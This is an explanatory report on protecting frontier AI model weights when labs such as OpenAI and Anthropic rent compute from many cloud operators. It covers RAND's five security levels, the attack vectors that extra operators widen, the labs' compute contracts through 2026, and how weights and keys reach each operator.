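# Multi-provider compute and the security of AI model weights

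## Model weights, cloud operators and the five security levels

The companies that develop large AI models, usually called labs, rent much of their computing power, and by 2026 the biggest labs rented from many providers at once. To run a model on a rented machine, a lab has to put the model's weights there. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Can a lab that keeps its weights with many providers still protect them from the strongest attackers, the intelligence services of the most capable states?

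The usual scale for judging the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that ranks attackers and defenses on five levels. RAND addressed its advice to AI labs, so applying the scale to a lab that uses several cloud providers takes some interpretation.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

On disk, a large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using enormous amounts of text, until the model performs well. For a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the list takes up terabytes. This helps defenders a little, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the transfer of a memo.

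Theft is still attractive because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited 2024 figures of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. Besides the weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

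Theft also removes the lab's other defenses, as Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, explained in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. A thief who runs the model privately bypasses the API, the online interface where the lab can monitor customers' requests. The thief can also undo any training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

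A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the thief's copy works without any further contact with the lab and can be copied again. In 2023 someone published the weights of Meta's Llama, and in 2024 a Mistral model called Miqu appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nevo played down both leaks because Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral had also been fairly relaxed about its model. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to steal weights from a lab that guards them. The Mistral leak is still instructive because, according to the company's chief executive, an employee of a customer to which Mistral had given the model uploaded it.

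Encryption only partly solves this problem. A lab can encrypt weights on a disk and on the way to a data center, but the chips that run or train the model need the weights in readable form in their own memory. These chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), are called accelerators. To produce each token, an accelerator multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, layer after layer. Training also needs readable weights because it keeps changing them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top level of RAND's scale, lists four activities that need direct access to the weights: training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning (training it further) and research into the model's inner workings. It also notes that data is unencrypted in accelerator memory during computation.

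A lab that runs its model on a rented machine must therefore put the weights on that machine. It may still be able to stop the machine's owner from reading them. This is the aim of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that RAND considered promising but not ready for production in mid-2024. Limiting people's access to the weights is easier. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require anyone to have free access to read the full weights, so a lab can let staff work through software that runs the model without letting them copy the weights.

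### Tenant, operator and perimeter

An operator is a company that runs the machines on which a lab's weights are stored or used, such as Amazon's AWS, Microsoft Azure or CoreWeave. The lab, as the customer, is the tenant. Who protects what depends on the service, but AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is typical. When a tenant rents virtual machines, AWS is responsible for everything from the building up to the host operating system and the virtualization layer, the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. The tenant is responsible for the guest operating system, its own applications, the firewall settings and the data, including who may access the data and how to encrypt it. Some duties apply to both. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and the tenant patches its own software. With a storage service, AWS takes on more, and the tenant is responsible only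 for the data, the encryption options and the permissions.

The cloud operator is responsible for all physical security. AWS says its customers "fully inherit" the physical and environmental controls. This benefits small companies, and RAND notes that at the lowest level of its scale, organizations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers. The arrangement is less reassuring for a lab worried about foreign intelligence services, because the lab has to accept the operator's guards, locks and technicians as they are. If it uses several operators, it relies on several sets of them.

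A perimeter here is everything that one operator administers and that an attacker must get through to reach the weights: the buildings, the staff, the networks and the systems that control access. It includes the control plane, the software with which an operator creates, configures and moves its customers' machines and storage. Physical security and outside contractors are also part of it. RAND's catalogue of real incidents includes a burglary at a Chicago data facility, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the burglars incapacitated a guard and carried off servers. The thieves who took customers' financial data from the retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.

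The lab has its own perimeter, made up of its offices, employees and accounts, however many operators it hires. A lab with four operators therefore has five perimeters to worry about, and it directly administers only one. The perimeters are also connected, because a lab engineer's account may give access to machines at all four operators.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND staff interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND then defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against the attacker category with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND sequel about protecting research ideas, uses the same definitions.

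| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but legitimate access |
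| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge, access built up over decades |

The last two rows are further apart than they may look. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so attacks of that strength are routine for them. OC5 covers the few targets they care about most. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or at least most of that attacker's operations, but only that one could plausibly say the same of a system at SL5.

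The third row combines criminal gangs, which have skill but no access, with disgruntled researchers, who have access but may not have much skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. The grouping matters for rented machines because the operator's technicians also have legitimate access to systems that hold the weights. Labs and their critics disagree over whether to count these technicians as insiders.

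To decide which defenses belong at each level, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each category of attacker. If an attacker scored above 1 for a method, the matching level had to include a defense against it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence clearly rules out the idea that ordinary industry practice is enough. He also said that those who think defense is hopeless overstate their case, because states are known to have sought some secrets and failed to get them. That still leaves a wide range of possible views about how much protection is enough. The upper levels are based on informed judgment, and RAND did not offer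 them as a compliance standard.

RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that standard products and practices could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected a lab to need help from the national security community. Weights are harder to protect in use than in storage. RAND described storing them cut off from every outside network, but it made an exception for weights in production and called for more research on how to serve a model to customers under such protection.

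Later assessments have not overturned the verdict. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority state operations. The March 2026 draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues treats SL5 as a goal to have within reach by 2028 or 2029. Labs do not publish their current security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The question of security across many operators therefore adds to a problem that is still unsolved for a single operator.

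### The attacks that extra operators make easier

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to military seizure of a data center, and RAND found real-world precedents for the great majority. Most apply to any company with secrets, but a few are directly relevant to a lab that places its model with several compute providers.

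One of them is the existence of additional, less secure copies. RAND had in mind backups, researchers' working copies and leftover checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) that the security team has neglected or forgotten. Uber once lost user data this way, when attackers found database backups outside its main production systems. A copy at a second operator differs because the lab put it there on purpose and presumably knows about it. It becomes the kind of weakness RAND described if the second operator guards it less well than the first guards the main copy, or if the lab loses track of what it left behind. As RAND warns, an attacker can then take that copy, however good the security around the main one.

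Cloud operators fit even more closely into the category of vendors with access to information. Their access is unusually deep, and they have vendors of their own. If a supplier can reach sensitive data, an attacker can break into the supplier without touching the target's own network. Attackers working for a group based in China got into the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

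The item that RAND calls physical access to devices in other locations covers laptops and phones away from the office, such as at home, in a hotel room or at an airport inspection. RAND's examples include the suspected copying of US Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop on a trip to China in 2007. Every new operator brings more administrators who also travel with their devices.

Two further methods target whole organizations. In what RAND calls an organizational leverage attack, an adversary gains financial or legal power over a company, perhaps through an innocent-looking investment, and later uses it to force access. In organizationally approved access, the company's leaders knowingly cooperate, either for payment or under a court's authority, as with an internet wiretap that the FBI used around 2000. RAND was thinking of pressure on the lab, but an adversary could also use either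 method on a cloud operator, which has its own investors, creditors and governments to satisfy. RAND added that organizations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will find their weights much harder to secure. For a lab that rents machines, security therefore also depends on where each operator's sites are.

Nevo described security as roughly a "weakest link" game, in which the most important attack to fix is the one the defender currently handles worst. This is why weights are in principle easier to protect than research ideas, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, are scattered through code, documents and people's heads. A lab can gather its weights on a few servers and guard those, but it loses some of that advantage with each operator it adds.

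### Confidentiality and availability

Labs still have good reason to add operators, because doing so can help keep their models available. Security specialists distinguish availability (keeping information usable whenever its owner needs it) from confidentiality (keeping it secret) and integrity (keeping it free from tampering). RAND's report is about confidentiality, but it assumes that commercial models have to be online nearly all the time and acknowledges that this limits how far a lab can isolate them.

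Running a model at two operators makes it harder to take offline but easier to steal. If fire, a power failure or a software fault stops one operator, the other can keep serving customers, provided it has the capacity and does not depend on whatever failed. An attacker would have to disable both operators to take the model offline, but could steal the weights from whichever is easier to breach. Adding a better-defended operator does not remove this risk, because the copy at the weaker one remains. The lab gains secrecy from the stronger site only if it moves the weights there and deletes the old copy, which leaves it without a spare.

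How much a second copy of the weights raises the risk of theft depends on the attacker. Two well-run data centers may be about as safe as one against an amateur. But an OC5 operation has years to study both sites and the money to try each, so a second site helps it far more.

Attackers can also exploit a lab's need to keep its service running to get past its security. RAND describes operations that disrupt a critical service in the hope that engineers rushing to restore it will bypass a defense, for example by plugging a debugging device into an isolated system. At SL5, RAND would forbid that connection even during a critical production failure. A lab with paying customers waiting would find this rule hard to follow, and a spare copy of the model at another operator is one of the few things that would make it easier.

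## Which companies run the labs' machines, and why

### OpenAI and the end of Azure's exclusivity

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and for about five years OpenAI trained and served its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The exclusivity ended in stages. In June 2024, the two companies and Oracle announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's cloud, formally as an extension of Azure. In January 2025, when OpenAI launched its Stargate data center program, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, so OpenAI could rent elsewhere only after giving Microsoft the chance to supply the machines.

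OpenAI used this freedom quickly. In March 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, and by September two extensions had raised the total to $22.4 billion. In July OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. (The industry measures AI data centers by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) That summer OpenAI also arranged to run services on the cloud of Google, whose Gemini models compete with OpenAI's (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026).

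Microsoft dropped the right of first refusal in late 2025, in an agreement that also let OpenAI become a for-profit business. In return, OpenAI pledged to spend $250 billion on Azure. Within days, OpenAI (2025) announced a $38 billion, seven-year agreement with AWS for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI said it would start using them immediately to answer ChatGPT users and train new models.

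OpenAI's second deal with Amazon, in February 2026, caused friction with Microsoft. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS also became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal, Foley writes, but took no legal action. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract again. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot or will not provide what they need, but OpenAI may now sell all its services through any cloud.

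Microsoft also keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, although the license is no longer exclusive. Because Microsoft can use the models itself, OpenAI presumably could not remove all its weights from Azure just by moving its own work elsewhere.

Two newer agreements will add much less well-known operators. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The whole campus is 10 gigawatts, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A Bloomberg story about what appears to be the same project, in Pike County, Ohio, put OpenAI's share at up to roughly 8 gigawatts (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*). In November OpenAI signed a six-year contract with TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave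 OpenAI deal*).

| OpenAI's operator | Agreement | Chips | Work | State in late 2026 | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Since 2019; $250 billion pledged in late 2025 | Mainly Nvidia | Training and inference | In use | Yes |
| Oracle | Since June 2024; 4.5 GW more agreed in July 2025 | Nvidia | Training and inference | First Stargate site, in Texas, in use since 2025; others to follow | No |
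| CoreWeave | March 2025, extended to $22.4 billion | Nvidia | Training and inference | In use | No |
| Google Cloud | Summer 2025; size undisclosed | Undisclosed | Running OpenAI's services | In use | Yes |
| AWS | $38 billion, November 2025; 2 GW of Trainium planned in February 2026 | Nvidia GB200 and GB300; Trainium | Training and inference | In use; all the Nvidia capacity due by the end of 2026 | Yes |
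| SB Energy | August 2026; up to roughly 8 GW | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Not built; first 800 MW expected by 2028 | No |
| TensorWave | November 2026; 457 MW | AMD MI455X | Undisclosed | Delivery to start in the first half of 2027 | No |

### Anthropic, from two clouds to a rival's data center

Anthropic never depended on a single cloud in the same way. Google and Amazon both invested in it in 2023 and supplied it with machines, with Amazon as the "primary" provider. In November 2025 it added Microsoft Azure and Fluidstack, which builds dedicated AI data centers, and in April 2026 it added CoreWeave.

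In May 2026, Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a supercomputer in Memphis, from SpaceX. SpaceX is a direct competitor because it had absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, a survey from June 2026, describes a lease of the entire machine, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal may also include Colossus II. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, citing SpaceX's securities filing, reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to both Colossus and Colossus II. xAI had moved part of its training to newer machines, so if the deal does include Colossus II, Anthropic may be sharing a site with its competitor.

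Anthropic and SpaceX then signed further agreements through October, which raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Anthropic's prospectus, published before it listed its shares in November 2026, makes its contracts much easier to compare than OpenAI's. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines. The table gives those minimums and mostly follows Converge Digest for the physical size of each deal and the work it supports.

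| Anthropic's operator | Agreement | Chips | Work | State in late 2026 | Builds rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Partner since 2023; at least $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, for up to 5 GW | Trainium | Training and inference | In use; nearly 1 GW of newer Trainium chips due by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Partner since 2023; at least $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033 | Google TPUs | Training and inference | In use; over 1 GW planned for 2026 and more from 2027 | Yes |
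| Microsoft Azure | November 2025; at least $44.9 billion from November 2026 to June 2033, for up to 1 GW | Nvidia | Inference and bursts of training | Contract term has just begun | Yes |
| Fluidstack | November 2025; $50 billion of sites in Texas and New York | Largely supplied by Broadcom | Built around Anthropic's needs | Construction began in 2026 | No |
| CoreWeave | April 2026; size undisclosed | Nvidia | Mainly inference | Phasing in since mid-2026 | No |
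| SpaceX | May to October 2026; up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Nvidia | Mainly inference | In use; full delivery expected in December 2026 | Yes |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Anthropic may terminate | No |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Waiting for financing | No |

Anthropic owns very little of this equipment. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic also plans to have its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct, but Forlini explains that partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The plan may give Anthropic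 more say over how a site works, but a partner's staff will still run the building.

### Signed contracts and running machines

The totals for compute commitments in the news are a poor guide to where a lab's weights are today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion in its amended filing of November 10, 2026, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Some of the rest may never lead to a working data center. Anthropic stated in the previous version of the filing, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), that about $213.8 billion was for arrangements that could still be canceled or that depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding money or a building.

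Lambda and Nscale, both specialist GPU clouds, belong in this group. Nick Patience, writing on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, noted that Anthropic had gained the right to end its Lambda contract after Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a facility. Nscale still had to find financing. Such contracts put no weights at risk until there are machines to hold them, but they do suggest what kind of company may hold weights later. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the largest commitments from AI labs with the suppliers' annual revenue and reports a ratio of 3,133 for Nscale and 2,057 for SB Energy. Companies growing that fast will have to expand their security staff about as quickly as their data centers.

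SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, by contrast, are easy to cancel, but its machines are already running. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. SpaceX may already be Anthropic's largest operator by current spending. In the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion. If Bloomberg is right and the two companies book the payments in similar ways, about half of that spending went to SpaceX, which is also a competitor.

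That share could grow. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running. Sean spread the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly over their contracts and got roughly $34 billion a year combined. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with those clouds. A large part of Anthropic's models may be running on SpaceX's machines, even though SpaceX's contract is among the shortest and least firm that Anthropic has with its operators.

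By late 2026, each lab was using machines run by about five operators. OpenAI used Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and AWS, while Anthropic used AWS, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX and was just starting with Azure. The number of companies involved may be higher, because operators also rent from one another. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from third parties was running late. A lab that signs with Azure may therefore have its model in a building that Microsoft does not run.

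### Why the labs keep adding operators

Labs use several operators mainly because no single one can supply enough machines soon enough. Anthropic's third-quarter results are good evidence for this. The company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations were the two main causes of its swing from an operating profit to a loss. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid so much more if its existing clouds could have supplied the same machines.

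Colossus 1 was attractive because it already existed. SpaceX could hand over the capacity within about 30 days, whereas OpenAI will wait until about 2028 for the first part of its Ohio site. SpaceX could spare the machine because it had trouble using it efficiently. Converge Digest cites reports that xAI was getting only around 11% of the chips' theoretical computing power out of Colossus 1, partly because of slow connections to other buildings. Even with Colossus 1, Anthropic's customers ran short. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Some of those limits are commercial choices, so the survey supports the argument that Anthropic was short of chips but doesn't prove it.

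Chips are scarce, and so are power and buildings. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. For Anthropic Direct, the company secures sites early and commits to particular chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, rising to more than 15 in 2028. A lab planning to grow this fast takes capacity wherever a site with electricity is available.

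Price is a weaker explanation for the number of operators. Anthropic says that its software for assigning work to different chips and clouds helps to keep costs down. This is plausible, since a lab with several suppliers can run each job where it is cheapest. But the operators Anthropic added in a hurry made its computing more expensive. It spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. It plans to lower costs by replacing short-term rentals with long leases through Anthropic Direct. If that works, cutting costs could eventually reduce the number of operators.

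Different chips suit different work, and some are available from only one or two companies. A lab that wants Trainium has to use AWS. Google is the usual source of its TPUs (tensor processing units, chips designed for AI), although Zinner notes that it will be only one of several providers for the TPU capacity Anthropic has ordered for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic (2026) said it uses three kinds of chip partly so that it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them". Converge Digest suggests a rough division of labor, with large training runs on Trainium, high-volume inference on TPUs and sudden extra demand on Nvidia GPUs, but AWS and Google each handle both training and inference for Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that its software for routing work among chips, which by then covered AMD chips too, had required years of investment.

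In the same announcement, Anthropic said that using a variety of platforms made its service more resilient. Other sites can take over only if they have spare capacity, and in late 2026 they often may not, since a lab that is already turning work away has little to spare. Using several operators also protects a lab against a supplier's financial failure, which is a real possibility. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15% in November, Patience reports, a sign that lenders saw a substantial risk of not being repaid.

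Labs also use several clouds to reach customers. Many large companies already buy their computing from one cloud, and they find it easier to add an AI model to that account than to approve a new supplier. In April 2026 Anthropic advertised Claude as the only frontier model on sale through all three of the largest clouds. OpenAI could not freely sell through all three until Microsoft changed their contract that month. A lab does not always need to keep a copy of its weights in a cloud to sell through it, because the cloud can pass each request to machines elsewhere. But a customer that wants its data to stay within its own cloud gives the lab a reason to place a copy there.

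Investment ties are easier to document, because Anthropic had to disclose the terms. Zinner reports that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April 2026 agreement and offered up to $15 billion more. Amazon releases that additional money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, partly on conditions tied to compute contracts with third parties. Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, also lends it money for the rent. Anthropic would therefore lose financing as well as computing power if it left one of these suppliers. In OpenAI's second deal with Amazon, OpenAI similarly agreed to buy Trainium capacity and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion.

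Labs may also want more operators so they can bargain better with each one. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it, could put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning concerned commercial information rather than theft of weights, but it comes from the same worry about relying on a rival. OpenAI's history suggests that having alternatives helps. Microsoft repeatedly loosened its terms as OpenAI found other suppliers, though OpenAI also gave it a $250 billion pledge and other concessions.

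It is less clear how much bargaining power the labs have gained. Anthropic can leave its agreements with the three big clouds only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, except that it can also drop Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Patience thinks these clouds, which own most of the capacity, still have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. So a lab may find it easy to add an operator but hard to drop one, even after the shortage that led to the deal has passed.

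### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has much less need for outside operators. It designs its own TPUs, builds its own data centers and trains Gemini in them, so it both develops the model and employs the technicians. It is still a huge target, with many sites and staff, but it need not trust another company's control plane for its main operations. It may also have found it easier to meet demand. In the Futurum survey, 32% of companies using Gemini reported slowed or blocked work, the lowest figure of the three, even though Google was also renting machines to Anthropic and OpenAI at the time.

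Google does, however, allow Gemini to run outside its own data centers. Since 2025 it has offered the model on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on servers in a customer's data center. Customers such as government agencies can run it with no connection to the internet. In January 2026 Google and Apple announced that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. The models in these places may be smaller or adapted, so an attacker who reached one would not necessarily get Google's best model. Google still has the advantage of choosing where to send copies for customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to send theirs to other companies' machines to run their business.

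Meta and xAI fall in between, since both have their own large data centers but have also used other companies' machines. In 2025, Oracle announced that xAI would train and run Grok models on Oracle's cloud, and Microsoft began hosting Grok on Azure. Meta, which long published the weights of its main models, introduced a closed one, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta had already signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, so some of its closed models may also run outside its own data centers.

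## How weights and credentials reach each operator

When a new operator's machines are ready, the lab has to deliver the model and give the machines permission to run it. Labs publish little about how they do this, but much of it can be inferred from the clouds' documentation and the labs' job advertisements.

### From the training cluster to the chip

The table follows one finished model to a second operator in the simplest case, where the lab runs its own software on rented machines.

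| Step | What happens | Who administers the system | Are the weights readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Accelerators finish training and save the weights as files | First operator runs the machines, lab runs the training software | Yes, in memory |
| Central store | Lab keeps its master copy | Usually a cloud operator; lab sets the permissions | Only to accounts with permission |
| Encrypted transfer | Lab's software copies the files to the second operator | Lab, both operators and the network companies between them | Not on the way, but often at both ends |
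| Regional storage | Second operator keeps a copy near the machines that will run it | Second operator; lab sets the permissions | Only to accounts with permission |
| Key release | A key service lets an approved machine decrypt the files | Second operator or the lab | Not in the key service itself |
| Host memory | A server loads the weights | Second operator runs the machine, lab runs the software | Yes, unless the hardware encrypts its memory |
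| Accelerator memory | The chips run the model | Same as for host memory | Yes, for the calculation itself |

Encryption in storage protects a file if someone steals the disk, but not if someone steals a credential that can read the file. A cloud storage service normally encrypts every file and decrypts it automatically for any account with the right permissions.

Permissions therefore matter more than encryption at this stage. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company managed them for its research on Azure. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held weights, and the access expired after a set time. OpenAI reached that storage over private connections and blocked outgoing traffic to any destination not on a short list. A lab with such a list has to add an entry for every operator it sends a model to.

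OpenAI's storage has since become more spread out. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Compute*, a 2026 job advertisement, mentions a "federation layer" that presents cloud and in-house stores to users as a single system. The same team builds the software that copies data between regions.

Key release is the last point at which the lab can refuse access to the weights. Clouds usually encrypt a large file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key that stays inside a key management service. A machine that needs the file sends the encrypted data key to this service, which checks the machine's permissions before returning the decrypted data key.

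A cloud provider may be able to use a master key that belongs to its customer. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says that customers who adapt a model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to AI models, can encrypt it with their own master key. Bedrock then creates a standing permission to decrypt with that key. Similarly, a lab that keeps its master key in the second operator's key service leaves both the encrypted file and the means of decrypting it with one company. The lab could instead hold the master key elsewhere and release data keys only after attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs.

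Once a server has loaded the weights into its memory, they can be reached by software including the operating system, the virtualization layer and the cloud's administrative tools, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Some systems bypass the host's memory and send weights straight from storage to the accelerators. In AWS's *Accelerate LLM model loading and increase context windows with GPUDirect*, a test file system delivered about 94 gibibytes a second, enough to supply a 2-terabyte model in about 20 seconds. Labs want this speed so they can start new copies of a model quickly. Reading an entire model is therefore normal traffic inside a data center, so a defender who hopes to detect a theft by the volume of data has to watch the traffic going out.

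### Four hosting arrangements

Access to the weights depends largely on who runs the software around them. Labs and operators divide that work in four main ways, and a lab may use more than one with the same operator.

#### The lab runs its own software on rented machines

In OpenAI's research on Azure in 2024, the lab's staff could reach the weights if their permissions allowed it, and the operator decided what its own staff could do. AWS said there was "no mechanism for any Amazon employee" to get into customers' machines that use Nitro, its virtualization system, or to see the data customers send to an accelerator, according to AWSInsider (2024). The promise covers both Trainium and Nvidia machines, and AWS named model weights among the data it wanted to be unable to access itself. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) added that its service terms make the restriction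 legally binding. It also claimed there is mathematical proof that the software separating virtual machines lets no unauthorized information pass between them.

These AWS promises cover machines while they are running. Stored weights and keys are in other AWS services, where access depends on the lab's permissions and on how AWS built each service. A lab that also rents from a GPU cloud or SpaceX would need equivalent promises from each provider.

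Some rented machines are "bare metal", meaning the lab gets the whole physical computer and installs its own operating system. The operator then has less software on the machine, but its technicians can still touch the hardware and may control the small management computer inside each server, which can restart the server or replace its firmware remotely. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to secure bare-metal machines from the firmware up, including these management computers, and to design attestation for them.

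#### The cloud serves the model as its own product

Amazon Bedrock is the clearest case, because AWS states that it operates the "inference stack" (the software that runs the model) for Claude on Bedrock. AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each model developer, and the developers cannot access these accounts, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This keeps developers from seeing customers' prompts, but also from logging in to check on their own weights.

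Anthropic's job advertisements suggest a less clear division of labor. *Staff / Senior Software Engineer, Cloud Inference* describes a team that handles Claude on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, from running the model to "day-to-day operations". Most likely, Anthropic writes and tests much of the software, and AWS runs it in accounts that Anthropic cannot access. These documents don't specify exactly how the two companies divide the work.

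AWS staff face restrictions too. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a post about a newer engine for running models on Bedrock, AWS says that none of its operators can sign in to the underlying machines. It says Mantle leaves out the usual remote login tools, accepts only signed software updates, and uses attestation for the services that handle weights. However, AWS's explicit promise is about customer data such as prompts and answers. If nobody can sign in, nobody should be able to read the weights that way either, but AWS does not say who can read the stored copies before Mantle loads them, or who can approve and sign an update.

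"Zero operator access" also has exceptions, at least for prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may keep all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what its automatic filters flag.

Google runs a similar service. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* lists the most capable Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, among those Google operates, but does not cover who at Google can access the weights. Google also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, so an old model could stay on Google's machines after Anthropic has retired it elsewhere.

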